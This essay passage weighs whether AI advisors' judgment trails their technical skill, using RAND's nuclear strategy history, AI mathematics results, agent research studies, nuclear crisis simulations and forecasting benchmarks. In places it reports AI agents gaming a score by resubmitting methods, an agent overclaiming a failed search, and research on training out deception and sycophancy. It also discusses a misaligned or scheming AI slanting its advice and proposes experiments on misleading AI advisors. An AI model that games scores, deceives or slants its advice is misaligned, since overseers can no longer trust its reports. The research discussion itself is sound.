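The danger to bombers on the ground is the best example here of an insight that came late. The danger became urgent in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and the government paid for bases before RAND had an answer. RAND's study needed no scientific discovery. Brodie had nearly asked the question in 1946, and a capable team could probably have started on it in 1949. More analysts would have helped, as would an AI advisor that noticed the assumption about cities.

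The hydrogen bomb is a different case because the government's own scientific advisers gave Truman's administration their opinion in time, and Truman decided against it. A better-argued memo might have changed his mind, but he didn't lack advice. Anyone who wanted a different decision needed more influence over him, or a way to reassure him about what the Soviet Union would do.

The Franck Report is harder to classify. The disagreement was partly about aims, since the Interim Committee cared most about ending the war while the Chicago scientists cared most about what came after it. But it was also partly about how soon the Soviet Union could build a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought it might need twenty years, and a leader who believed him had much less reason to worry about an arms race. Nobody in 1945 had a record of past forecasts that showed whom to believe.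 Officials therefore had no good way to recognise the report's insight, and the board of an AI company faces the same problem of verification.

More analysis or a better advisor helps mainly when insight is late. When insight is ignored, advisors need a track record, access to decision-makers and, if possible, decision-makers who ask the question themselves, as the Air Force did in 1951. Judging by the dates above, more of the important failures came from advice that was ignored or heeded slowly than from a lack of advice. The list may exaggerate this, because historians remember warnings that came true and forget the many that didn't. An official in 1945 would have had to pick Franck's forecast out from all the others.

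### Luck, harm and influence

The absence of nuclear war doesn't show that the strategists eventually got it right. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year since the first Soviet test, the chance of getting through the next 77 years without one would be about 46 per cent. If good strategy had cut the risk to 0.1 per cent a year, the chance would be about 93 per cent. A tenfold cut in the annual risk only doubles the chance of survival, so survival is weak evidence of how high the risk was. During the Cuban missile crisis, officials advised Kennedy to invade without knowing that the Soviet forces on the island already had short-range nuclear weapons, which no theory of deterrence could have revealed.

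Some strategic ideas were dangerous in themselves. After Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States use its temporary superiority to impose disarmament on other countries, and he accepted that this might take a war or two. Other strategists proposed fighting limited wars with nuclear weapons. Wohlstetter thought a few of those proposals were reckless, but his critics thought his own approach made nuclear war seem too reasonable. In 1962, the British physicist P. M. S. Blackett wrote that Wohlstetter had not thought deeply or imaginatively enough about what a nuclear war would be like.

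They disagreed mainly about whether any sane government would strike first. Wohlstetter argued that leaders compare risks, and that even a terrible gamble can look better than the alternatives. He and his colleagues pointed to Japan, whose leaders in 1941 debated whether the attack on Pearl Harbor had a 60 or a 40 per cent chance of success, leaned towards the lower figure and went ahead. This is a good reason not to rely on an enemy's caution, but it doesn't show how likely the Soviet Union was to attack. RAND itself said in 1956 that it didn't think an attack was imminent.

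Useful advice can also create new dangers. Wohlstetter conceded in his 1959 essay "The Delicate Balance of Terror" that keeping bombers alert and dispersed made an accidental war somewhat more likely. The Air Force's supporters drew a more convenient conclusion from the essay. A response in Air & Space Forces Magazine, also titled *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, used it to argue that American strength must be "overwhelming", though RAND had said in 1956 that adding bombers without protecting them wouldn't solve the problem.

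Some historians doubt that the theorists influenced policy much. Bruce Kuklick argues in *Blind Oracles* (2006) that the theorists mostly supplied justifications for what officials already wanted to do. Even the basing study gives him some support, since Wohlstetter and his colleagues acknowledged that the Air Force was already changing its plans because the Soviet stockpile was growing. Other people were working on the problem too. RAND's *The Cost of Decreasing Vulnerability of Air Bases by Dispersal* (1952) had estimated the cost of spreading out a group of heavy bombers. The Air Force might have reached a similar policy without Wohlstetter, perhaps a year or two later. Avoiding that delay could still have mattered, but it is a smaller achievement than his admirers suggest.

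Robert McNamara's experience as Secretary of Defense supports the same conclusion. The war plan that the United States adopted in the autumn of 1962 followed his view that the main targets should be enemy forces instead of cities. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he then began to back away from that view, partly because the armed services could use it to justify bigger budgets. Theory did shape the war plan in this case, but McNamara then lost control over what interested parties could use it to argue for.

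### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Progress in AI could improve the analysis of AI, whereas more powerful bombs did not help RAND's analysts work faster in 1956. An AI advisor might reduce the 22 months of work on the basing study to weeks. It would have more trouble shortening the briefings that followed, because officers had to hear the case, raise objections and get used to the idea. The briefings took up to nine months, even though the Air Force had ordered the study. That is as long as the whole window in the earlier example in which an AI system's time horizon doubles every 89 days.

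The analysis was also independent of the technology it assessed, which AI advice about AI can't be. RAND depended on the Air Force for money and had reason to please it, but the B-47 bombers whose basing it studied couldn't bias its reports. Nuclear strategists had to worry about accidents and unauthorised launches, but their weapons had no aims of their own. A misaligned AI system would have such aims and could slant its advice about whether to trust AI.

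Governments owned the bombs, and a few officials made the largest decisions on particular days. Wohlstetter knew whom he had to persuade and which years the Air Force's plan covered. But AI companies sell their systems to the public and improve them continually, so a study of when to hand over AI research would have no single decision-maker to persuade, and its conclusions could go out of date with the next model. Commercial demand also makes restraint harder. Truman could have refused the hydrogen bomb without taking a product away from anyone, but a government that halts a leading AI model deprives customers of a useful tool and the company of revenue.

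## Tests of whether judgment lags behind technical skill

AI developers can try a model out on hundreds of practice problems before asking it for advice, which the Air Force couldn't do with RAND's analysts before asking them where to base its bombers. The results help test the prediction that AI will get good at building before it gets good at understanding. If the prediction is right, a model should do much better on work that people can check than on work that takes judgment.

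### Mathematics

In 14 months, AI went from failing nearly every problem on Tier 4 of FrontierMath to solving nearly all of them. The tier is the hardest part of a set of unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI maintains. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reports that the best score rose from about 5 per cent when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports an intermediate score of 13 per cent for GPT-5 Pro. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI rounds the latest score to 98 per cent and calls the tier saturated.

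The first and last scores are not strictly comparable because they come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and has the solutions to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems. This probably didn't help GPT-5 Pro much, because five of the eight problems it solved across two runs were among the 20 that Epoch keeps private.

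Open problems have no answer key, and OpenAI noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether a research-level proof is correct without expert review. Mathematicians can do part of this checking with Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing problems, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reports that all ten came with Lean proofs.

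On 6 October OpenAI released a much larger and less thoroughly checked set of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which ruined an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that the company also revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly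 serious ones.

A success rate is hard to work out from the release. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

Even when a proof has been verified in Lean, people still have to check that it matches the written version. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, together with a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean version doesn't correspond to the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a real solution, so the computer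 probably verified a good proof that differs from the one in the paper.

Mathematicians also can't use Lean to judge whether a result is new, clear or worth having. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the 722 manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. The key step in one of Astra's results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, and Scientific American reports that mathematicians found it less original than it first appeared.

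### Open-ended research

AI agents now do well at much of coding too. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which agents beat human experts at training small language models efficiently. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, an agent built and released an iPhone app by itself. Tasks like these have a clear definition of success. Kirgis and colleagues wanted to see how agents would do on research questions with no score to improve.

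They used a method they call *shadow evaluation*. They found two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control those personas. The other was about how a model that works on tables of data can detect that new data differs from what it has seen before. For each paper, they gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the main research question, six days, $3,000 to run the model, computing power for experiments and web access. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's work as if they were reviewing it for the conference.

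The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. Before the results came in, 12 collaborators had estimated the chance of at least a weak acceptance, and their median estimate was 30 per cent.

The agents handled the engineering much better than the collaborators expected. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered had thought the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the surrounding software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable papers.

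The agents' first ideas were also sensible, and the original authors recognised some of their early approaches in them. The agents went wrong when those ideas did badly in their first tests. In the study of personas, the agent set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other study, the agent tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". The agent had about 110 hours left but never started again. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

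A separate copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper, reviewed each of the agents' drafts and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts, though it mixed serious ones with minor complaints. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. In Johnson and colleagues' terms, they were good at lower-level strategies but poor at metacognition, because they kept improving a paper when they should have asked whether to abandon it.

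Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents fail. Agents that could answer half of such questions well would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time, and at the 30 per cent success rate that the collaborators expected, they would do so about half the time. The agents' logs are better evidence because they show what went wrong. Most of the same faults appeared when Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second study with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. That agent ran out of money in just over two days, before it could run experiments large enough to settle the question. It did improve on the first run in one respect, by finding a dataset with real-world changes instead of artificial ones.

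The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Some of the researchers who designed the study acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The study also required each agent to produce a paper, which may have encouraged it to present a failed search as a finding. The researchers couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company limits the model's abilities in frontier AI research. These are good reasons not to generalise from the grades, but they don't explain why an agent would ignore its own plan to explore for 42 hours.

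An AI like this could run the trial for a board that is deciding whether to automate its company's research, but the board would be in danger if it relied on the AI to notice that the trial had failed.

### Alignment research with a score

The same model did much better when people gave it something to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and concealing uncertainty.

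Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. Each agent would read about earlier methods, propose a new one, spend about half an hour training a small model with it, and send the result to a separate program that scored it on three to five benchmarks. The agents could see how each other's methods had scored, but not the test questions. Chen and colleagues also withheld one benchmark that the agents didn't know existed. For all ten problems, the method that scored highest on the known benchmarks also improved the result on the hidden one. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

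They then asked 28 experienced researchers to spend up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. This comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. In a fairer comparison, agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, so human guidance on what to try produced no detectable improvement on the benchmarks.

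People had already supplied much of the judgment, however. They had decided which behaviours were bad, chosen benchmarks to measure them and banned various shortcuts. The agents were also no more adventurous than those studied by Kirgis and colleagues, and 98 per cent of their methods for sycophancy used the same basic technique. But on two of the problems they switched to a different kind of training once it scored better. The agents in the Kirgis study never made a change that large, despite repeated written criticism. Current agents may find it easier to act on scores than on written criticism.

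The score also made cheating possible, and Chen and colleagues detected it in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

Some of this work could improve AI advisors directly. Sycophancy and hidden uncertainty both make an advisor worse, and developers already have benchmarks for them. They may be able to bring *A* forward by automating the search for remedies. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. Some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked for days, so a researcher would need many long runs to test a remedy.

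### Simulated nuclear crises

Researchers can test strategic judgment by putting models in a simulated crisis and seeing what they do, since they can't hold back a benchmark with the right answers. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the other's next move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

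| Share of games in which the model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| reached tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| won, when there was no deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| won, when there was a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, to represent accidents. No model ever chose any of the eight available actions that involved some kind of concession, even when it was losing. Threats seldom worked, and opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of moves at the nuclear level.

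GPT-5.2 escalated much further when a game had a deadline. It seldom used nuclear weapons in games without one, and it lost all of those games against the other models. When there was a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game, and its median peak on an escalation scale that ends at 1,000 rose from 175 to 900. An official who had tested the model only without deadlines would have thought it cautious, perhaps too cautious, and might then have consulted it in a real crisis when an ultimatum was about to expire.

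These alarming results don't show that the models had bad judgment by the game's standards. Claude won all its open-ended games against other models by threatening more than its opponents and stopping short of all-out war, while restrained play lost. The models were also playing characters, and the instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable. Payne had no human players in the same games, so the comparison with people relies on history. An earlier study that he summarizes, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), did have a human baseline. In a simulated crisis between the United States and China, it found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

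The models often identified a danger but didn't act on it. Before the final turn of one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of making empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike. It still predicted another empty threat, and lost. In another game, Claude wrote that it might be giving too little weight to the risks of escalation, then escalated sharply on the same turn. The agents that kept polishing papers their own reviewer had rejected made a similar mistake.

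For an AI advisor, this weakness may matter less than it would for one that makes decisions by itself, because a person can act on a warning that the model ignores. But it isn't yet clear whether the warnings mean anything. Payne told the models to assess themselves on every turn, so some of their doubts may have been routine. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the AI reviewer recognised bad work or would have rejected anything, because both research papers were bad.

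### Moral and philosophical judgment

The crisis games also suggest that moral language is a poor guide to moral judgment. GPT-5.2's explanations repeatedly expressed concern about limiting harm, both in the games where it held back and in those where it didn't, so someone who read only the explanations would have had trouble telling the two apart. It described one nuclear campaign as "strictly limited to military targets".

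A study that asks people to compare moral advice from an AI and an expert ethicist has the same problem. It measures perceived quality, and the advice people prefer may be worse. Perceived quality is still useful for predicting how readily people will adopt an AI advisor, which affects *L*. Ethicists would be better judges than the public because they could spot contradictions and missing considerations. But where ethicists disagree, their ratings would partly measure how closely the AI's views matched their own.

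Some of the mathematics manuscripts that Bauerschmidt would have deleted may well be correct, however bad the writing is, and a Lean proof can settle the question. Moral philosophy has no equivalent test, so the flaws in a bad argument that reads well may never be detected.

Decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, comes closer to having an answer key. In Newcomb's problem, you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what is already in the closed box. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because doing so is strong evidence that the money is there. If the predictor is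 right 99 per cent of the time, the evidential calculation gives an expected payoff of $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

A test can measure the quality of a model's reasoning by checking whether it correctly works out what each decision theory recommends. Asking the model which theory is right shows only which one it favours, because philosophers haven't settled the question. A model could therefore get full marks for technical skill in decision theory while its judgment about which theory to follow remained untested. The board would also be asking a question without a settled answer if it asked an AI advisor how to treat digital minds.

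### Ability or measurement

Part of the gap between technical skill and judgment comes from how people measure them. A mathematical result counts as a success if it is correct, but the reviewers of the two AI research papers also graded clarity, significance and originality. If mathematicians graded OpenAI's manuscripts the same way, the results would look less impressive. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems, Infobae reports.

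But measurement explains only part of the gap. Claude Opus 4.8 searched well for training methods but poorly for answers to open-ended questions, and some of its failures violated undisputed standards. For instance, both research papers exceeded a nine-page limit, and the agents broke explicit rules about how long to explore.

The true gap could also be larger than the tests suggest. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues (2026) worry about research that looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. The papers Kirgis and colleagues collected were bad enough for experts to reject with confidence. A more capable model might write a paper with a subtler flaw and get it accepted, so a future acceptance would be weaker evidence of good judgment than these rejections were of bad judgment.

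It is also unclear whether the gap has narrowed from one generation of models to the next. Technical scores have clearly risen, but few tests of judgment have stayed the same while the models changed. Anthropic's models gained on human researchers in its comparisons of research decisions. These gains suggest real improvement, though the company was testing its own products. In crisis simulations, models tended to escalate in both 2024 and 2026, but the games were too different to reveal a trend. Kirgis and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with and without extended reasoning. With it, the model read the literature more carefully and wrote better, but it made the same basic mistakes.

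Stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra in September, have appeared since both studies of AI research. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of the newer models on a larger set of papers. They can't simply repeat the old test, because the original paper on personas is now public and a newer model could look up the answer. Each generation of models will need new questions, and if it does better, someone will have to judge whether the models improved or the questions were easier.

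## Forecasting accuracy as an early sign of better judgment

Forecasting is the part of judgment that people can measure best. New questions come up in the news every week, and later events show which forecasts were right, so nobody has to agree in advance on what a good answer would look like. On questions about the next few months, the best AI systems now do about as well as the best human forecasters, but it is less clear whether this makes them good advisors.

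### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

score = (*p* − *o*)².

Lower scores are better. Suppose the board asks two advisors how likely a rival is to release a new model by June, and one says 70 per cent and the other says 90 per cent.

| Forecast | Score if the rival releases it | Score if it doesn't |
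|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

The advisor who forecast 90 per cent scores slightly better if the release happens and much worse if it doesn't. If events like this happen 70 per cent of the time, forecasts of 70 per cent will average 0.21, while forecasts of 90 per cent will average 0.25, the same as answering 50 per cent to everything. Forecasters therefore get the best average score by reporting what they believe, and overconfidence worsens their average even when they are usually right.

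### Benchmarks and tournaments

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests how well AI systems predict future events and compares them with superforecasters. Half of the 500 questions in each round are *market questions*, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The other half are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from regularly updated records such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts.

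An early comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, gave superforecasters an average Brier score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, a score of 0.101 (lower is better). Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the institute projected that they would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that they probably had. The top system, from the British startup Cassi, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy (p = 0.41). Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were too, though with lower p-values (0.14 to 0.16). Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none, and the institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

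Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often concern one-off events, while looking up a lot of data helps on dataset questions. In April, the superforecasters still led on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). By August, Cassi led by 76.6 to 75.6. Higher scores are better on this index, and answering 50 per cent to every question earns 50.

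The superforecasters' index on ForecastBench worsened by almost five points in four months, although they made no new forecasts. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, explains that 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions on 21 July 2024, and that their index changes because ForecastBench rescales it as new questions come in. The AI systems have since answered different questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects to comparing improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has a financial interest in the comparison, but the Forecasting Research Institute also says its own comparison becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

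The forecasting platform Metaculus makes a fairer comparison, because people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Its spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 questions about events between January and May, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver. Ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answered 99 of these questions. Metaculus combined the Pros' forecasts and, separately, those of the ten best bots, then scored the two teams against each other. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the full series.

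| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The bots made no visible progress against the Pros for the first year, then closed nearly the whole gap in under a year. An extrapolation from the first four tournaments would have been badly wrong. As late as February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models would not pass the Pros until mid-2027, though this was for models with a standard prompt, which do somewhat worse than the specialised bots in the table.

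The best individual forecasters are still human. In Wilson's individual rankings for the summer, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. The spring result was also less even than the averages suggest. Metaculus reports that the Pros did better on 64 per cent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the Cup rewards being close to the truth for as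 long as possible, which may favour bots because they can update their forecasts day and night. A forecaster who works with Preseen, one of the startups, calls such tournaments "exhibition results" in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). The Pro tournaments are better evidence, and they suggest that AI and human forecasters are nearly tied.

### How the scores can mislead

A model tested on past events may have had access to the answers. ForecastBench and Metaculus avoid this by using only questions about future events, but developers still use past events to improve their bots because they can rerun the same question as often as they like. In 2024 a team led by Danny Halawi kept later information out by letting its system read only a few websites whose articles were easy to date. This excluded most of the web, as Finnveden notes in his article for Forethought. A startup's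 claims about its accuracy on past events therefore deserve less weight than its results in a live tournament.

Copying is a bigger problem on ForecastBench. Each market question comes with the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due. According to Dominus, a forecaster who submitted that price would have scored 70.9 on the August index. The superforecasters, who also saw the prices, scored less than five points higher, and Cassi's system less than six points higher. Without the prices, the institute's basic models scored 51.5, barely better than answering 50 per cent to everything. With the prices they scored 68.1, which is still lower than they would have scored by copying the price.

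Dominus tested 527 sets of forecasts and found that 442 were significantly worse than the price. None was demonstrably better after he corrected for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters each beat the price when tested alone, and Dominus thinks testing them alone is fair because other people had singled them out before he began. This reasoning holds for the superforecasters, who were always the benchmark, but it is weaker for Cassi because the institute singled it out for its high score on the same leaderboard.

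Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots, so the bots can't have nearly tied with the Pros by copying them, but they may have found prices for similar questions elsewhere. Betting against a market is a more direct test. FutureSearch, another startup, made 6 per cent on a $100,000 portfolio between June and September by betting where its AI disagreed with the market price, though a few months of profit from one company is at best weak evidence.

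Many of the questions are also easy. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100, so traders think they are nearly settled. Skill barely changes a forecaster's score on these. If the true chance of an event is 3 per cent, a forecaster who always says 3 per cent will average a Brier score of 0.0291, and one who always says zero will average 0.0300.

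That difference of 0.0009 would be too small to detect in any tournament, but it could matter enormously to the board. An advisor that treated every 3 per cent risk of disaster as zero could still have an excellent Brier score. Testing whether an advisor handles small risks well would require a great many questions about unlikely events, scored separately from the rest.

Finally, nearly all the evidence concerns the near future. The Metaculus tournaments run for about four months. ForecastBench puts a new system on its main leaderboard 50 days after it enters, and on a preliminary one after about ten. People find distant events much harder to forecast. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen about as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the startup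 Mantic, thinks human judgment is still better than AI at forecasting years ahead, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

### From good forecasts to good decisions

Suppose the board asks whether handing over its AI research in June would cause a serious incident within a year, and an advisor with a superb record answers 10 per cent. The board still has to decide whether a 10 per cent risk is acceptable. It may not have thought of handing over one team's work while people check it daily. It may also have asked about the wrong period, if the worst problems would take three years to appear.

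Knowing the limits of one's knowledge is one part of wisdom, and Brier scores measure it quite well because they penalise overconfidence. They don't measure how well forecasters choose questions, because the tournament's organisers set the questions. They also treat every question as equally important.

But cheap forecasts could help with the choice. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At that price, the board could get forecasts for 50 variants of its plan and see which details change the risk. It might find a better option, though a person or an AI would still have to think of the variants.

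The way AI has caught up in forecasting is also a reason for caution. The forecaster who works with Preseen thinks AI's judgment is generally worse than people's, but that judgment matters less in forecasting than he used to believe. People rely on judgment partly because they don't have time for a full analysis, whereas AI does. For one question in the Cup, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. If AI wins through this kind of research, forecasting scores could rise a lot while judgment improves only a little. The advantage would also shrink on the board's questions about handing over research, which have no historical base rates to look up.

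The board mostly needs *conditional* forecasts, which predict what will happen if it takes a particular action. About a year before Astral Codex Ten published *The AI Forecasting Agenda* in November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute's experts thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, and were preparing a better test. Cassi disagrees. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*, the company says it is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them to institutions, but it has an obvious interest in saying so.

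An accurate conditional forecast can still mislead a decision-maker. Suppose ten AI companies have reassuring safety test results and ten have worrying ones. Eight of the first group hand over their research, each with a 5 per cent risk of disaster, and only two of the second group do, each with a 40 per cent risk. An advisor could correctly forecast a 12 per cent risk "if a company hands over its research", because that is the average among the companies that do. But the average would be 22.5 per cent if all 20 companies did, and a board with worrying test results would face a 40 per cent risk if it chose to hand over its company's research.

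The board needs a *causal* forecast, a forecast of what difference its own choice would make. An advisor can get closer to one by including more of the circumstances, such as the test results. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but feasible for AI. At least one company is already trying something similar. Nobody has shown how well it works, and in the real world nobody sees what would have happened after the other choice.

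The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, to test how well AI can forecast the effects of a decision. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure what that decision caused. The game is much simpler than the world, but it can at least show how much less accurate an AI is at these causal forecasts than at ordinary ones.

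Timing is again a problem for long-range forecasts. If the board must decide in June and its question is about the next five years, the forecast can't be scored until five years after *D*. A good record on short-range questions may persuade the board to listen sooner, which shortens *L*, but it doesn't show that *A* has passed for the five-year question.

### Medium-range forecasting as a laboratory

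Finnveden's idea of testing styles of reasoning on questions that resolve within 1 to 12 months could partly get around this. He would use these questions to study how to forecast over longer periods, and would check that each AI system had actually reasoned as instructed.

He wants lessons that people can understand. If arguments from analogy turn out to do badly, people can apply that finding to a question about 2040. But they have little reason to expect a 100,000-word prompt to work at longer range if nobody knows why it improves the scores.

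The laboratory would also study deception. One group would make an AI advisor as subtly misleading as possible, and another would take its advice and try to notice when it was misleading them. Finnveden argues that if people believed terrible forecasts about the next six months, they should assume that a scheming AI could mislead them about the next ten years. This experiment may be more useful to the board than another tournament, because it tests the people as well as the AI.

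The argument is weakest where it moves from forecasts over months to forecasts over years. Metaculus instructs its own bots, in their standard prompt, to put extra weight on the status quo because the world changes slowly most of the time. That is good advice for a question about the next three months. But if an arrangement has a 2 per cent chance of ending each month, it has a 94 per cent chance of lasting three months and only a 9 per cent chance of lasting ten years. A laboratory that has only medium-range questions might teach forecasters to favour the status quo without teaching them when not to.

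Researchers could use past-casting, with models trained only on old data, to check whether the rules that worked over six months still worked over 25 years. To get many such models at once, Finnveden suggests feeding a model its training data in chronological order and saving copies along the way. Developers would have to choose this approach before starting an expensive training run, and nobody knows whether it would make the model less capable, so he recommends trying it on small models early. More recently, Forethought has suggested that such models might be the most useful near-term investment in AI forecasting.

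This check is better at ruling out bad rules than at confirming good ones. As Shulman pointed out, history contains few large events and they influence one another, so a rule could fit the last 25 years by luck. Some of the future may also be unknowable. Weather forecasts become useless beyond about 15 days because the atmosphere is chaotic, and a good advisor should be able to tell the board when its question is similarly unpredictable.

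### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts about AI itself would probably help soonest, because they bear directly on when the board will have to decide and because human forecasters have been bad at them. Astral Codex Ten reports that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous problems in mathematics, during the year. In September, OpenAI released its solution to one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem.

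Some experts don't think this needs a special explanation. Events with a 5 per cent chance do sometimes happen, and many questions about AI depend on the same underlying trend, so 20 wrong answers may all come from one mistake. Others suspect that forecasters' usual method fails here. Forecasters start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little. That works in most fields, but in AI a simple, broad idea, such as that more computing power keeps producing better models, may have done better.

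AI forecasters have made the same mistake, so there is no evidence yet that they would correct it in human forecasts. Telling them to assume a fast pace doesn't seem to help. The institute's experts said an AI told to do this just raises its estimates on every question about AI, without working out what the assumption implies. Such a system may therefore be a poor guide to which policies would make a fast takeoff safer.

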